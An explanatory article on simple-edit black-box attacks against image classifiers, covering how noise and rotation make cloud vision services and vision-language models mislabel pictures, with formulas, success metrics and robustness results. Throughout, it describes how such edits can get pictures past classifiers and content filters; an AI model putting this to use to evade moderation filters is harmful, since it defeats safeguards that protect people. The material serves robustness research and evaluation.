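# Simple image edits as black-box attacks on image classifiers: noise, rotation, colour-channel removal and blending

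## What a simple-edit attack is and how its success is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "teapot". Companies use classifiers to sort and search photographs and to block pornographic or violent ones. A simple-edit attack is an attempt to make a classifier return a wrong label by altering the picture with an everyday image operation, without any knowledge of how the classifier works. The usual edits are random noise, rotation, removing two of the three colour channels, conversion to greyscale, and blending with a second picture. Each takes a few lines of code. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) tested noise on Google's commercial service, and *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) tested the wider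 set of edits on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255 that give the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Goodman and Wei used, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, which are chains of simpler functions called layers. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples* that each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights, adds constants and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. The last layer produces one score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the top-1 label.

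An image classifier learns to recognise a cat from labelled pictures, without anyone writing a rule for it. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a measure of error on those pictures, and the final weights determine how it labels a new one. We can expect it to be accurate only on pictures from the same source as the training pictures. This may help explain why an unusual edit could cause a mistake even when it doesn't change what the picture shows.

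A customer of a cloud vision service sends a picture and gets back a list of labels, without seeing the model's weights or layers. In Google's service, each entry in the list has a text description, a score between 0 and 1, and a second number for how relevant the label is to the picture, according to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* reference page. For adult or violent content, the service returns a verbal grade from "very unlikely" to "very likely" rather than a number.

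Hosseini and colleagues printed one such list from 2017, for a photograph of an antelope. It began with "mammal" (92%), "gazelle" (91%) and "vertebrate" (90%). After they added noise, the list became "ecosystem" (84%), "leaf", "forest" and "flower". The labels overlap and the percentages do not add up to 100, so the top-1 label can change without the classifier being wrong. This would have happened if "gazelle" had overtaken "mammal" by a point or two. Anyone who scores an attack on such a service therefore has to decide beforehand which answers count as right. Hosseini and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the labels were completely different, while Goodman and Wei used pictures of cats and checked whether the top-1 label was "cat".

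### Adversarial examples, and what the attacker knows

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give the usual two conditions for an adversarial example: the classifier labels the altered picture differently from the original, and the two pictures are "visually similar". An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, as when someone wants to get a picture past a filter, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Simple edits suit untargeted attacks, since rotating a picture does not steer the classifier towards a chosen label.

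Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to send inputs and read the predictions. A cloud service gives every paying customer this kind of access.

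An optimised attack searches for a change fitted to one picture and one model. With white-box access, the attacker computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel value to increase the model's error. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient, or locate the boundary between two labels, by sending the model many slightly different pictures. Goodman and Wei defended simple edits partly because they need fewer queries, and cited an optimised attack that needed 104,342 on average. That argument is somewhat weaker now, because NIST reports that recent methods typically need under 1,000. A simple edit still needs only one query, or none if the attacker uses the picture without testing it first.

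### When an edited picture is still the same picture

A simple-edit attack succeeds when the classifier's top-1 label becomes wrong but a person looking at the edited picture still recognises what it shows. Without the second condition, an attack would be trivial, because anyone can make a classifier fail by painting the picture black.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this kind of change a content-preserving perturbation. The attacker may alter a picture of a particular person, for example, as heavily as he likes, so long as it clearly remains a picture of that person. They contrast this with an indistinguishable perturbation, which a human could not detect. Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed assumed small, roughly indistinguishable changes, but they found no compelling example of a real product whose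 attacker would need to hide the changes this well. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright detector, for instance, can crop the picture oddly or add a large border, because the audience will tolerate it. Serban and colleagues share this doubt and add that in most cases no human supervises the classifier. Simple edits are content-preserving but not indistinguishable, since anyone can see that a picture is speckled or upside down.

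There is no agreed limit on how much an attack may change an image. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a rigorous definition of "visually similar" would require a formal account of human perception, which nobody has. The definition would also have to allow for the viewer's circumstances, since Gilmer and colleagues note that people detect more differences when they have more time and a reason to look. Researchers have mostly used a distance between the two images' lists of pixel values instead, such as the number of pixels that changed, the straight-line distance between the lists, or the largest single change. If the distance is small enough, the images look alike. But images can also look alike when the distance is large, and rotation is the standard example.

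Rotating a 224-pixel-wide picture by one degree moves a point at the middle of the right-hand edge, 112 pixels from the centre, by about two pixels. This hardly changes the pixel values in a patch of plain sky, but in fur, print or a wire fence it puts bright pixels where dark ones were, in thousands of places. The viewer notices almost nothing, yet the distance between the two pictures' lists of pixel values becomes large. In an artificial picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a sideways shift of one pixel changes every value by the full 255, but the stripes look the same.

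### PSNR and SSIM

The commonest figure for pixel change in this work is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \cdot \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between original and edited values over all pixels and all three colours. If an edit makes every value 10 steps brighter, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 10·log₁₀(65,025/100), or about 28.1 dB. Doubling the shift to 20 steps lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB. The PSNR is infinite for identical pictures and 0 dB for the shifted stripes. Goodman and Wei, like Hosseini and colleagues, give 20 to 40 dB as the usual range, with higher values meaning the edited picture is closer to the original.

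Now suppose a different edit changes one value in a hundred by 100 steps and leaves the rest alone. The MSE is again 100 and the PSNR is again 28.1 dB, but this edit scatters coloured specks across the image, whereas the other brightened it slightly.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an attempt to measure similarity more as people see it. It compares small windows at the same position in both pictures for average brightness, contrast and pattern (whether light and dark fall in the same places), then averages the results over all the windows. Identical pictures score 1, and the score drops towards 0 as the common structure disappears. Uniform brightening lowers the score only slightly, and specks lower it more. Goodman and Wei treat values from 0.5 to 1.0 as good but give no reason for the cut-off at 0.5. SSIM also doesn't help much with rotation, because it compares windows at fixed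 positions and rotation moves the objects in the picture.

Neither figure replaces asking people whether they can still recognise the image. Hosseini and colleagues report no test with viewers. They base their claim that the content stays recognisable on their printed examples and on the known tendency of human vision to smooth out fine noise. That is probably enough for lightly speckled photographs, but it is weaker evidence for heavy edits, where it is less clear that people can still recognise the content.

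### Escape rate

The escape rate is the share of edited pictures whose top-1 label is wrong. By itself it can mislead, because classifiers also make mistakes on pictures that nobody has touched. Here are two invented services, each with 100 pictures and the same edit:

| Invented service | Wrong before the edit | Wrong after the edit (escape rate) | Rise | Newly wrong, among those right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
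| A | 5 | 45 (45%) | 40 points | 41 of 95 (43%) |
| B | 40 | 50 (50%) | 10 points | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The edit did far more damage to A than to B, even though B has the higher escape rate, because B was already inaccurate on unedited images. The case is realistic, since one of the four services in Goodman and Wei's test mislabelled 42 of 100 unedited cat images. Their paper also defines success inconsistently. Its formula requires the label after the edit to differ from the label before it, but its count requires the label after the edit to differ from "cat". A cat image labelled "dog" both before and after the edit is therefore counted as an escape, although it doesn't meet the formula's definition of success.

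Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, build the correction into their measure. They took test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and damaged them in 15 ways at five strengths each. For a network *f* and a type of damage *c* they compute

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

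where *E* is the share of wrong top-1 labels, *s* the strength, and AlexNet an older network that serves as the yardstick. The subtraction changes the story. ResNet-50, a later network, made errors on 23.9% of clean pictures against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its error on damaged pictures averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, which looks like progress in robustness. Once the clean error is taken off, Hendrycks and Dietterich find that the change from AlexNet to the ResNets is negligible. The newer networks simply got more pictures right before the damage.

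### Whether a random edit is an "adversarial example"

Researchers disagree about when to call an edited image an adversarial example. Hosseini and colleagues use the term for their noisy images because their definition requires only that the label changes while humans still recognise the content, however the change was made. They consider the attack more serious because the noise is random, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues also use the term broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. By their definition, a speckled photograph is adversarial if someone uploads it to dodge a filter, but not if the noise comes from a cheap camera. NIST's usage is similar in practice. It leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its scope, but its adversarial examples include phishing pages whose makers had only cropped, masked or blurred an image.

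Hendrycks and Dietterich reserve the word for small distortions crafted to confuse a particular classifier, and they list the 2017 Google test among studies of network fragility. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes the same distinction. It matters because average accuracy under common kinds of damage can be much higher than accuracy under the worst change an adversary can find. Engstrom and colleagues measured both for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on a ResNet-50. The network correctly labelled 76.0% of unedited ImageNet pictures and 67.9% after a random rotation, but only 45.0% when the attacker could try 31 angles and keep any that worked. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites work showing that networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

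Although Gilmer and colleagues use the term broadly, they give another reason to distinguish simple edits from optimised attacks. A procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of images, so a defender who has seen the procedure can generate such images and train on them. The images produced by an optimised attack, however, change whenever the model does.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reserve the term "adversarial example" for tiny crafted changes, but argue that these and failures under random noise are the same phenomenon. They start with a classifier that has a flat boundary between right and wrong labels. Suppose it mislabels 1% of noisy copies of a picture with 3,072 values, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of 5.54 from the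 original, but the nearest error must be at a distance of only 0.23. Although real networks do not have flat boundaries, the distances that Ford and colleagues measured were close to this prediction. If they are right, failures under random noise and tiny crafted changes lie in the same region of error, and an optimised attack finds the point in that region nearest the original picture.

The narrow camp is therefore right to distinguish two measurements, but has a weaker case for treating them as separate subjects. For simple edits, the practical difference is how many tries the attacker gets. Applying a single fixed edit to every picture gives an average-case figure, whatever the test is called. An attacker who can resend a picture with different edits is running a small worst-case search, which requires no gradients or knowledge of the model. When Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random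 combinations of rotation and horizontal or vertical shift on each picture and kept the worst, the same network's accuracy fell to 47.8%.

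## Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise

Noise suits an attacker who can send a picture more than once, because every random draw produces a new version of it. Most of the experiments use Gaussian noise, which shifts every value in the picture by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some values to black or white and leaves most unchanged. Both also occur without an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate Gaussian noise with low light, and impulse noise, their name for the coloured form of salt-and-pepper noise, with bit errors.

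### The two formulas

Write $x_{i,j,k}$ for the value at row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $k$, between 0 and 255. Gaussian noise replaces it with

$$\hat{x}_{i,j,k} = \text{clip}\left(x_{i,j,k} + z_{i,j,k}\right), \qquad z_{i,j,k} \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $z$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 255 into 255. Salt-and-pepper noise with density $p$ gives

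$$\tilde{x}_{i,j,k} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ x_{i,j,k} & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 255 & \text{with probability } p/2 \end{cases}$$

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 57 might shift the three values of an orange pixel, 200, 120 and 40, by 1.2, −0.4 and −0.9 standard deviations, or +68, −23 and −51. The sums are 268, 97 and −11, and clipping makes them 255, 97 and 0. The pixel is still orange, but much more vivid.

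For salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 10%, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each colour value. It sets the value to 0 if the number is below 0.05 and to 255 if it is above 0.95. With draws of 0.62, 0.97 and 0.31, only the green value changes, and the pixel becomes 200, 255, 40, which is yellow-green.

The formula treats the three channels separately, so the share of pixels that change is higher than the density. At a density of 14.25%, a pixel keeps all three values with probability 0.8575³, or 0.63, so 37% of pixels have at least one wrong value. At a density of 35%, 73% of pixels do.

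### How strong the noise is in decibels

The PSNR of both noises follows from the formulas. It is easiest on a scale from 0 to 1, where the 255² in the definition of PSNR becomes 1. Gaussian noise has mean 0, so without clipping its average squared change is simply its variance $v$:

$$\text{PSNR} \approx 10 \cdot \log_{10}(1/v)$$

Before clipping, Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.05 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 13 dB, and a variance of 0.20 gives 7 dB. Clipping pixel values to the valid range makes the actual change smaller, which raises the PSNR. On a uniform mid-grey image, clipping adds only 0.2 dB at a variance of 0.05 but about 2.3 dB at 0.20. In black or white areas, it cancels half of the noise draws, which adds about 3 dB.

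Salt-and-pepper noise moves a mid-grey value by 0.5 in either direction. The squared change is 0.25 and it happens to a share $p$ of the values, so the mean squared error is $p/4$ and

$$\text{PSNR} \approx 10 \cdot \log_{10}(4/p)$$

That gives 26 dB at a density of 1% and 20 dB at 4%. If a value is already black, half of the hits change nothing and the other half move it by the full range, so the error is $p/2$ and the PSNR is 3 dB lower. The PSNR for any real picture lies between these two cases.

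The Gaussian figures matter for reading the 2019 test of cloud services, because Goodman and Wei describe their noise ambiguously. They call their parameter *var* the variance, but the distribution they write down is N(mean, var²), which would make *var* the standard deviation. Their four settings mean very different things under the two readings:

| Setting | If it is the variance: standard deviation (steps of 255) | PSNR | If it is the standard deviation: standard deviation (steps of 255) | PSNR |
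|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57 | 13.0 dB | 13 | 26.0 dB |
| 0.10 | 81 | 10.0 dB | 26 | 20.0 dB |
| 0.15 | 99 | 8.2 dB | 38 | 16.5 dB |
| 0.20 | 114 | 7.0 dB | 51 | 14.0 dB |

The second reading exactly doubles the number of decibels. With the same three draws as before and a standard deviation of 13, the orange pixel would become 215, 115, 29, which is hardly a change.

The first reading is more likely, because Goodman and Wei made their images with Python libraries that included Skimage, whose noise function has a parameter, *var*, that is a true variance. The square in the formula is then probably a slip. On this reading the noise is very heavy, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the 0 to 1 scale at the lightest setting and 0.45 at the heaviest. *RECAP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, used standard deviations of up to 0.2 on the same scale. At 0.2 the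 noise was plain to see, but a viewer could still identify the object in question. Goodman and Wei report no test with viewers, so it is unknown whether people would still recognise all of their cats at the heaviest setting.

### Google's service in April 2017

Hosseini and colleagues ran their attack on 7 April 2017, on the demonstration page of Google's Cloud Vision service. They noted the service's labels for each clean picture, then sent a copy with 5% salt-and-pepper noise and raised the density by 5 percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. Across 100 ImageNet pictures, the average density needed was 14.25%, and 35% was enough for all of them. The service labelled a teapot "biology" at 10% noise and an airplane "bird" at 20%.

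Since the noise density rose in steps of 5 percentage points, an average of 14.25% means about three noisy copies per picture. No picture needed more than seven, which is very few queries for a black-box attack. The steps also make the average slightly too high, because a picture first misclassified at 15% might already have been misclassified at 11%. The true average threshold could be anywhere from about 9% to 14.25%.

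The noise was heavy, however. A density of 14.25% gives a PSNR of at most 14.5 dB, and 35% gives at most 10.6 dB, both well below the usual range of 20 to 40 dB. Predictably, the attack always succeeds with enough noise, since a density of 100% leaves nothing of the picture.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested the service's face and text detection. For faces, they used 40 portraits, half of women and half of men, and raised the noise until the service no longer found a face. This took 23.8% noise on average. For text, they show one picture in which the service found no text at a noise density of 35%, although the words were still easy to read. One picture is little evidence, but the 40 portraits suggest that the weakness went beyond labelling. They also write that Gaussian noise always worked if its variance was high enough. They don't say how high, so we can't tell from their results which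 of the two noises did more damage at equal strength.

These results describe the model behind Google's demonstration page on one day in 2017, and Google may have replaced it in the nine years since. Even in 2017, the service returned mostly the original labels when Hosseini and colleagues filtered out the noise first.

### What noise does inside a network

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in a photograph, but not in noise. Engineers describe this in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across the picture. Clear sky contains only low frequencies, while fur and print contain high ones. Most of the energy in a natural photograph, meaning the squared variation in its brightness, lies at low frequencies. Noise is drawn separately for each pixel, so its energy spreads evenly over all frequencies. The broad shapes in a noisy photograph therefore still come mainly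 from the scene, but much of the finest detail comes from the noise.

The first layer of a typical image network works on this fine detail. It slides small filters across the picture, and each filter multiplies the values under it by a set of weights and adds the products. Training usually turns many of these filters into edge detectors. The simplest edge filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The result is 0 in an even grey patch and 80 at a boundary where brightness rises from 100 to 180.

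If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 57 is added, the filter's response in the grey patch is the difference between two independent draws, which varies around 0 with a standard deviation of √2 · 57, or about 81. The noise alone therefore produces responses as large as those from a real edge, all over the patch. A filter that averaged nine neighbouring pixels would instead reduce the noise's standard deviation to 57/3, or 19.

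The false responses don't cancel out, because many of these networks use a non-linear function that sets negative results to 0 and keeps positive ones. If a response varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 81, its average after this function is about 81/√(2π), or 32. The next layer then receives a steady signal of edges from a part of the picture that has none.

Real filters are larger and more varied, so the arithmetic only illustrates the mechanism. Goodman and Wei printed the first-layer outputs of VGG19, an older network, for a clean and a noisy cat, but they did not measure the difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide better evidence. They found that multigrid networks, which process coarse and fine versions of the picture side by side, did noticeably better on noisy pictures than ResNets. We would expect this if the fine detail is the problem, because a coarse version averages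 neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the noise.

### People and networks on the same noisy pictures

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory test of whether people can still recognise what noisy pictures show. Each picture showed something from one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or bottle. It appeared for a fifth of a second before a pattern covered it, and the viewer had a second and a half to click on a category. Five people took the noise test, each viewing 1,280 pictures. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) chose among the same 16 categories.

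The noise was neither Gaussian nor salt-and-pepper. It was uniform, which means that each pixel shifted by an amount drawn with equal probability from anywhere between −*w* and *w*. The pictures were in greyscale at 30% of their normal contrast. People did better than the networks by a wide margin. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), gives exact figures for slightly different networks at a noise width of 0.1:

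| | Correct without noise | Correct with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 points |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 points |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 points |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 points |

Two of the three networks beat the people on clean pictures, and all three fell far behind once there was noise.

The low contrast makes noise of width 0.1 relatively stronger. At full contrast the equivalent width is 0.33, which gives a variance of 0.33²/3, or 0.037, and a PSNR of about 14.3 dB. This is close to the average needed against Google's service, 14.5 dB on mid-grey. People lost only 5 points at this level, even with so little time to look. The comparison is rough because the two types of noise differ and the Google pictures were in colour. Still, it supports the claim of Hosseini and colleagues better than their own examples do, at least for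 the average picture. It is weaker evidence for the pictures that needed 35%.

Geirhos and colleagues have no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, but rely on informal comparisons suggesting that people find it about as hard as uniform noise. The two are quite different for networks, and a network trained on one performed close to chance on the other.

As the noise grew, people still spread their answers across all 16 categories, but the networks' answers narrowed to a few. ResNet-152 classified almost every heavily noisy picture as a bottle, and AlexNet and GoogLeNet had done the same in the earlier version. The most frequent answer differed for other kinds of damage and did not simply match the most common categories in the training pictures. This pattern doesn't help an attacker who only wants to remove the right label, but it suggests that noise makes the network represent very different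 pictures in similar ways.

### Noise in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection of corrupted ImageNet photographs, made it possible to compare many networks on identical noise. Three of its 15 types of corruption are noise: Gaussian, impulse, and shot noise, which arises because light comes in separate particles. The noise scores below are each network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, without subtracting errors on clean images.

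| Network | Error on clean pictures | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 82 | 83 |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures and 43% fewer on pictures with altered brightness, but only about 20% fewer on noisy ones. Noise was one of the types of damage where progress had been slow.

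Some networks of the time did improve on AlexNet. Over all 15 types of damage, and after subtracting errors on clean images, ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, but Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 88.6 for ResNeXt-50, a related design, and 80.1 for the larger ResNeXt-101. They expected even larger networks to do better.

### Large vision and vision-language models

Image models have since grown much larger, and many are now trained on pictures with captions instead of pictures with a fixed set of labels. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with that of each possible label and picking the closest. Noise causes an error if it moves the picture's embedding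 closer to a wrong label's embedding than to the right one's.

Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, compared CLIP with two similar models from Google, SigLIP and ALIGN. They tested pictures from six fields, including driving, medicine and satellite imaging, and used a language model to select realistic kinds of image damage for each. The clearest result on noise comes from classifying photographs of faces by seven emotions. ALIGN was the most accurate on clean pictures, at 65% against 60% for CLIP and 58% for SigLIP. Even minimal noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy almost to chance, while the other two models remained robust.

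Training on a huge set of captioned images does not guarantee resistance to noise. ALIGN learned from more than a billion image-caption pairs, well over twice as many as CLIP. It uses an older type of image network than the CLIP version tested, which may partly explain its weaker resistance, though the models differ in too many ways to be sure. Koddenbrock and colleagues report a relative corruption error of 14.78 for ALIGN on faces, with CLIP set at 1. The ratio is so large partly because CLIP lost very little accuracy, which makes the divisor very small. ALIGN's total error on damaged faces was only 1.2 times CLIP's. Both figures pool noise with other damage such as blur and rotation.

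*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence from Bao and colleagues that CLIP's embeddings bunch together as image damage gets heavier, both within a class and between classes. This resembles the behaviour of the older networks that kept predicting "bottle". When classes are closer together, a smaller change in the embedding is enough to produce a wrong label.

The largest current models combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. Their losses under noise are mostly moderate. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), LLaVA, an open model that can use CLIP as its image network, fell from 61.9% to 57.4% on a set of questions about photographs under the heaviest noise. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models on 49 kinds of alteration, including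 Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. They conclude that the models often handle even severe noise well and that distortions of shape and resolution do far more harm, lowering scores by up to 34 points. Heavy shot noise lowered the Qwen models' scores on a test of visual perception by 5.1 points and Gemma's by 12.9.

Tests that ask questions about pictures can make a model's vision look more robust than it is, because the model can guess some answers from the question alone. Saxena and colleagues checked this by removing the pictures. Gemma's accuracy fell by 44.1 points without them, and heavy shot noise removed 29% of that contribution. For the Qwen models, the share was about 11%. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, removing the pictures lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points on average across the models tested, which leaves little accuracy for noise to remove.

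The same caution applies to a result for GLM-5.3, a recent large language model to which researchers had added vision. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10 made no clear difference to the model's score on MMMU-Pro. At 0.25 the score fell by 5.6 points, but the margin of error was ±5 points. On the more likely reading of Goodman and Wei, 0.25 is between their two lightest settings.

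Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, found larger losses, and in commercial models. They tested 14 systems that take text, pictures and sound together, using 273 questions. Human checkers removed damaged pictures and recordings that people could no longer make sense of, about a fifth of the total, so the failures cannot simply come from ruined material. Of seven kinds of visual damage, noise was the worst, while low resolution did almost nothing. The results for Google's Gemini models cover three generations:

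| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, heavy visual noise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.12% | 70.26% | 8.86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.40% | 73.00% | 9.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.15% | 73.57% | 10.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.40% | 63.55% | 11.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.95% | 67.79% | 13.16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.39% | 62.75% | 15.64 |

In both product lines, the loss is slightly larger in each new generation. With 273 questions, differences of one or two points could easily be chance, so this is not good evidence that the models are getting worse. But there is also no sign that they are getting better at handling noise itself, and Hendrycks and Dietterich saw the same pattern between AlexNet and ResNet. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost only 3.26 points under the same noise, so Gemini's losses are not typical of every company's models.

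Kang and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues disagree about how noise ranks against other damage. They used different models and questions, and each team set its own scale of strength, so "heavy" noise in one study may be mild in the other. The losses are more consistent in size: most of these models lose between 3 and 16 points under heavy noise, compared with 46 to 51 for the 2017 networks. Much of the old weakness therefore seems to have gone. This is only a loose comparison, because the newer models choose from a set of answers and sometimes also receive sound and text, while the older networks had only the picture. None of the newer studies repeats the 2017 attack, in which the service had to produce its own labels.

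If a content filter behaved like these models, noise that once changed the outcome for every picture would now change it for perhaps one in ten. But a filter may not behave like them, because it has to check huge numbers of pictures with little computation, and its owner may prefer a smaller or older network.

Noise can still cause severe failures when a model controls a robot from camera images. *StableVLA* (2026) reports that such a model's success rate on a set of long tasks fell from 93.2% to 59.2% at the third of five strengths of Gaussian noise, and to 3.4% at the fifth. On tasks that mainly required picking out the right object, the rate fell only from 96.0% to 83.0% even at the fifth strength. Impulse noise gave similar results. The robot probably still recognised most objects, but a long task requires many correct decisions in a row, and small errors from each image can add up to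 a failure.

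## Rotation

Unlike noise, rotation moves the contents of a picture and keeps their colours, apart from some blurring. People can recognise a cat at almost any angle, so an attacker who only has to preserve the content can rotate a picture by a large angle.

### How a program turns a picture

Engstrom and colleagues describe the edit by where each point ends up. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), a turn by the angle $\theta$ followed by a shift of $\delta u$ pixels across and $\delta v$ pixels along the other axis moves the point $(u, v)$ to a new position $(u', v')$, where

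$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

In practice a program usually works backwards. It goes through the pixels of the new picture one by one and computes where in the old picture each colour should come from, because moving the old pixels forwards would leave gaps. Without a shift, the source position is

$$u = u'\cos\theta + v'\sin\theta, \qquad v = -u'\sin\theta + v'\cos\theta$$

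In a 30-degree rotation, the new pixel at (10, 4) takes its colour from (10.66, −1.54). That position lies between four pixels, in columns 10 and 11 and rows −2 and −1. Bilinear interpolation averages the four, giving more weight to the closer ones. If a sharp vertical edge runs between the two columns, with the value 100 on the left and 200 on the right, the new pixel gets 166, a value found on neither side of the edge.

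Some source positions fall outside the old picture altogether. The program gives those pixels a fixed colour, usually black.

Rotation changes the orientation of the contents, blurs fine detail, and replaces the corners of the picture with black triangles. The blur is strongest for detail that varies independently from pixel to pixel, such as Gaussian noise. If the source position lies a fraction *a* of the way between two pixels, the interpolation weights are 1 − *a* and *a*, and their squares add up to 2/3 on average. Over both directions this leaves (2/3)², or 4/9, of the noise's energy, so rotating a noisy picture removes some of the noise.

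### How much the corners cost

Rotating a square image by 45 degrees inside its own frame cuts off about 17% of the image and leaves the same share of the frame black. If the sides have length 1, each corner of the image is 0.707 from the centre, but the edge of the frame is only 0.5 away, so the corner sticks out by 0.207. The part of each corner outside the frame is a right-angled triangle with an area of 0.207², or 0.043, and there are four of these triangles.

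For any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the share that survives is

$$\frac{2}{1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta}$$

| Angle | Share of the picture lost |
|---|---|
| 1° | 0.9% |
| 5° | 4.0% |
| 15° | 10.1% |
| 30° | 15.5% |
| 45° | 17.2% |
| 90° or 180° | 0% |

Most of the picture content that rotation cuts off is already lost by 30 degrees. Rotating a square picture by 90 or 180 degrees cuts off nothing, and it adds no blur because every source position lands exactly on a pixel. Any mistake a classifier makes on such a picture must come from the orientation alone.

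The attacker can also enlarge the frame to keep the whole picture. At 45 degrees the enlarged frame has twice the area, so half of it is black. If the service then shrinks the image to a fixed input size, the object becomes about 29% smaller in each direction.

### Why turning does more harm than shifting

The older classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over every part of the picture. If the picture shifts, each filter gives the same responses in a different place. Many of these networks then average each filter's responses over the whole picture, so in principle the shift doesn't change the averages.

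Rotating an image changes the filter responses. The edge filter from the noise example compares neighbouring pixels in the same row and gives 80 at a vertical boundary. After a sideways shift, it still gives 80 in every row. After a quarter turn, the boundary is horizontal, so neighbours in the same row are equal and the filter gives 0 everywhere. Another filter may detect horizontal edges, but the later layers have learned to recognise a cat from a particular combination of filter responses, and the rotated cat produces a different one. The network's design doesn't make the two combinations equivalent, so the network has to learn from examples that both indicate a cat.

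### Labels that change after a one-pixel shift

Even the tolerance for shifts is incomplete. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace part of the problem to subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some of its responses, such as every second one, to save computation. For example, if a filter responds only when a cat's ear is exactly under its centre, a layer that keeps only even positions will keep the response when the ear is on an even pixel and discard it when the ear is on an odd one. Later layers subsample again. In InceptionResNetV2, the combined factor is 60 in each direction, so the design guarantees identical results for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

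Azulay and Weiss measured the consequences with six networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In their mildest test, they cut a random square from each picture and resized it to the network's input size, then repeated this with the square shifted diagonally by one pixel. ResNet-50's top-1 label changed for 14% of the pictures in one software package's version of the network and 6% in another's. When they shrank each picture to about 100 pixels and moved it by one pixel on a black background, the figures rose to 29% and 20%. These percentages include changes from a wrong label to the right one, so they are not escape rates. But the shifts were too small to see, and they were not chosen to change the label.

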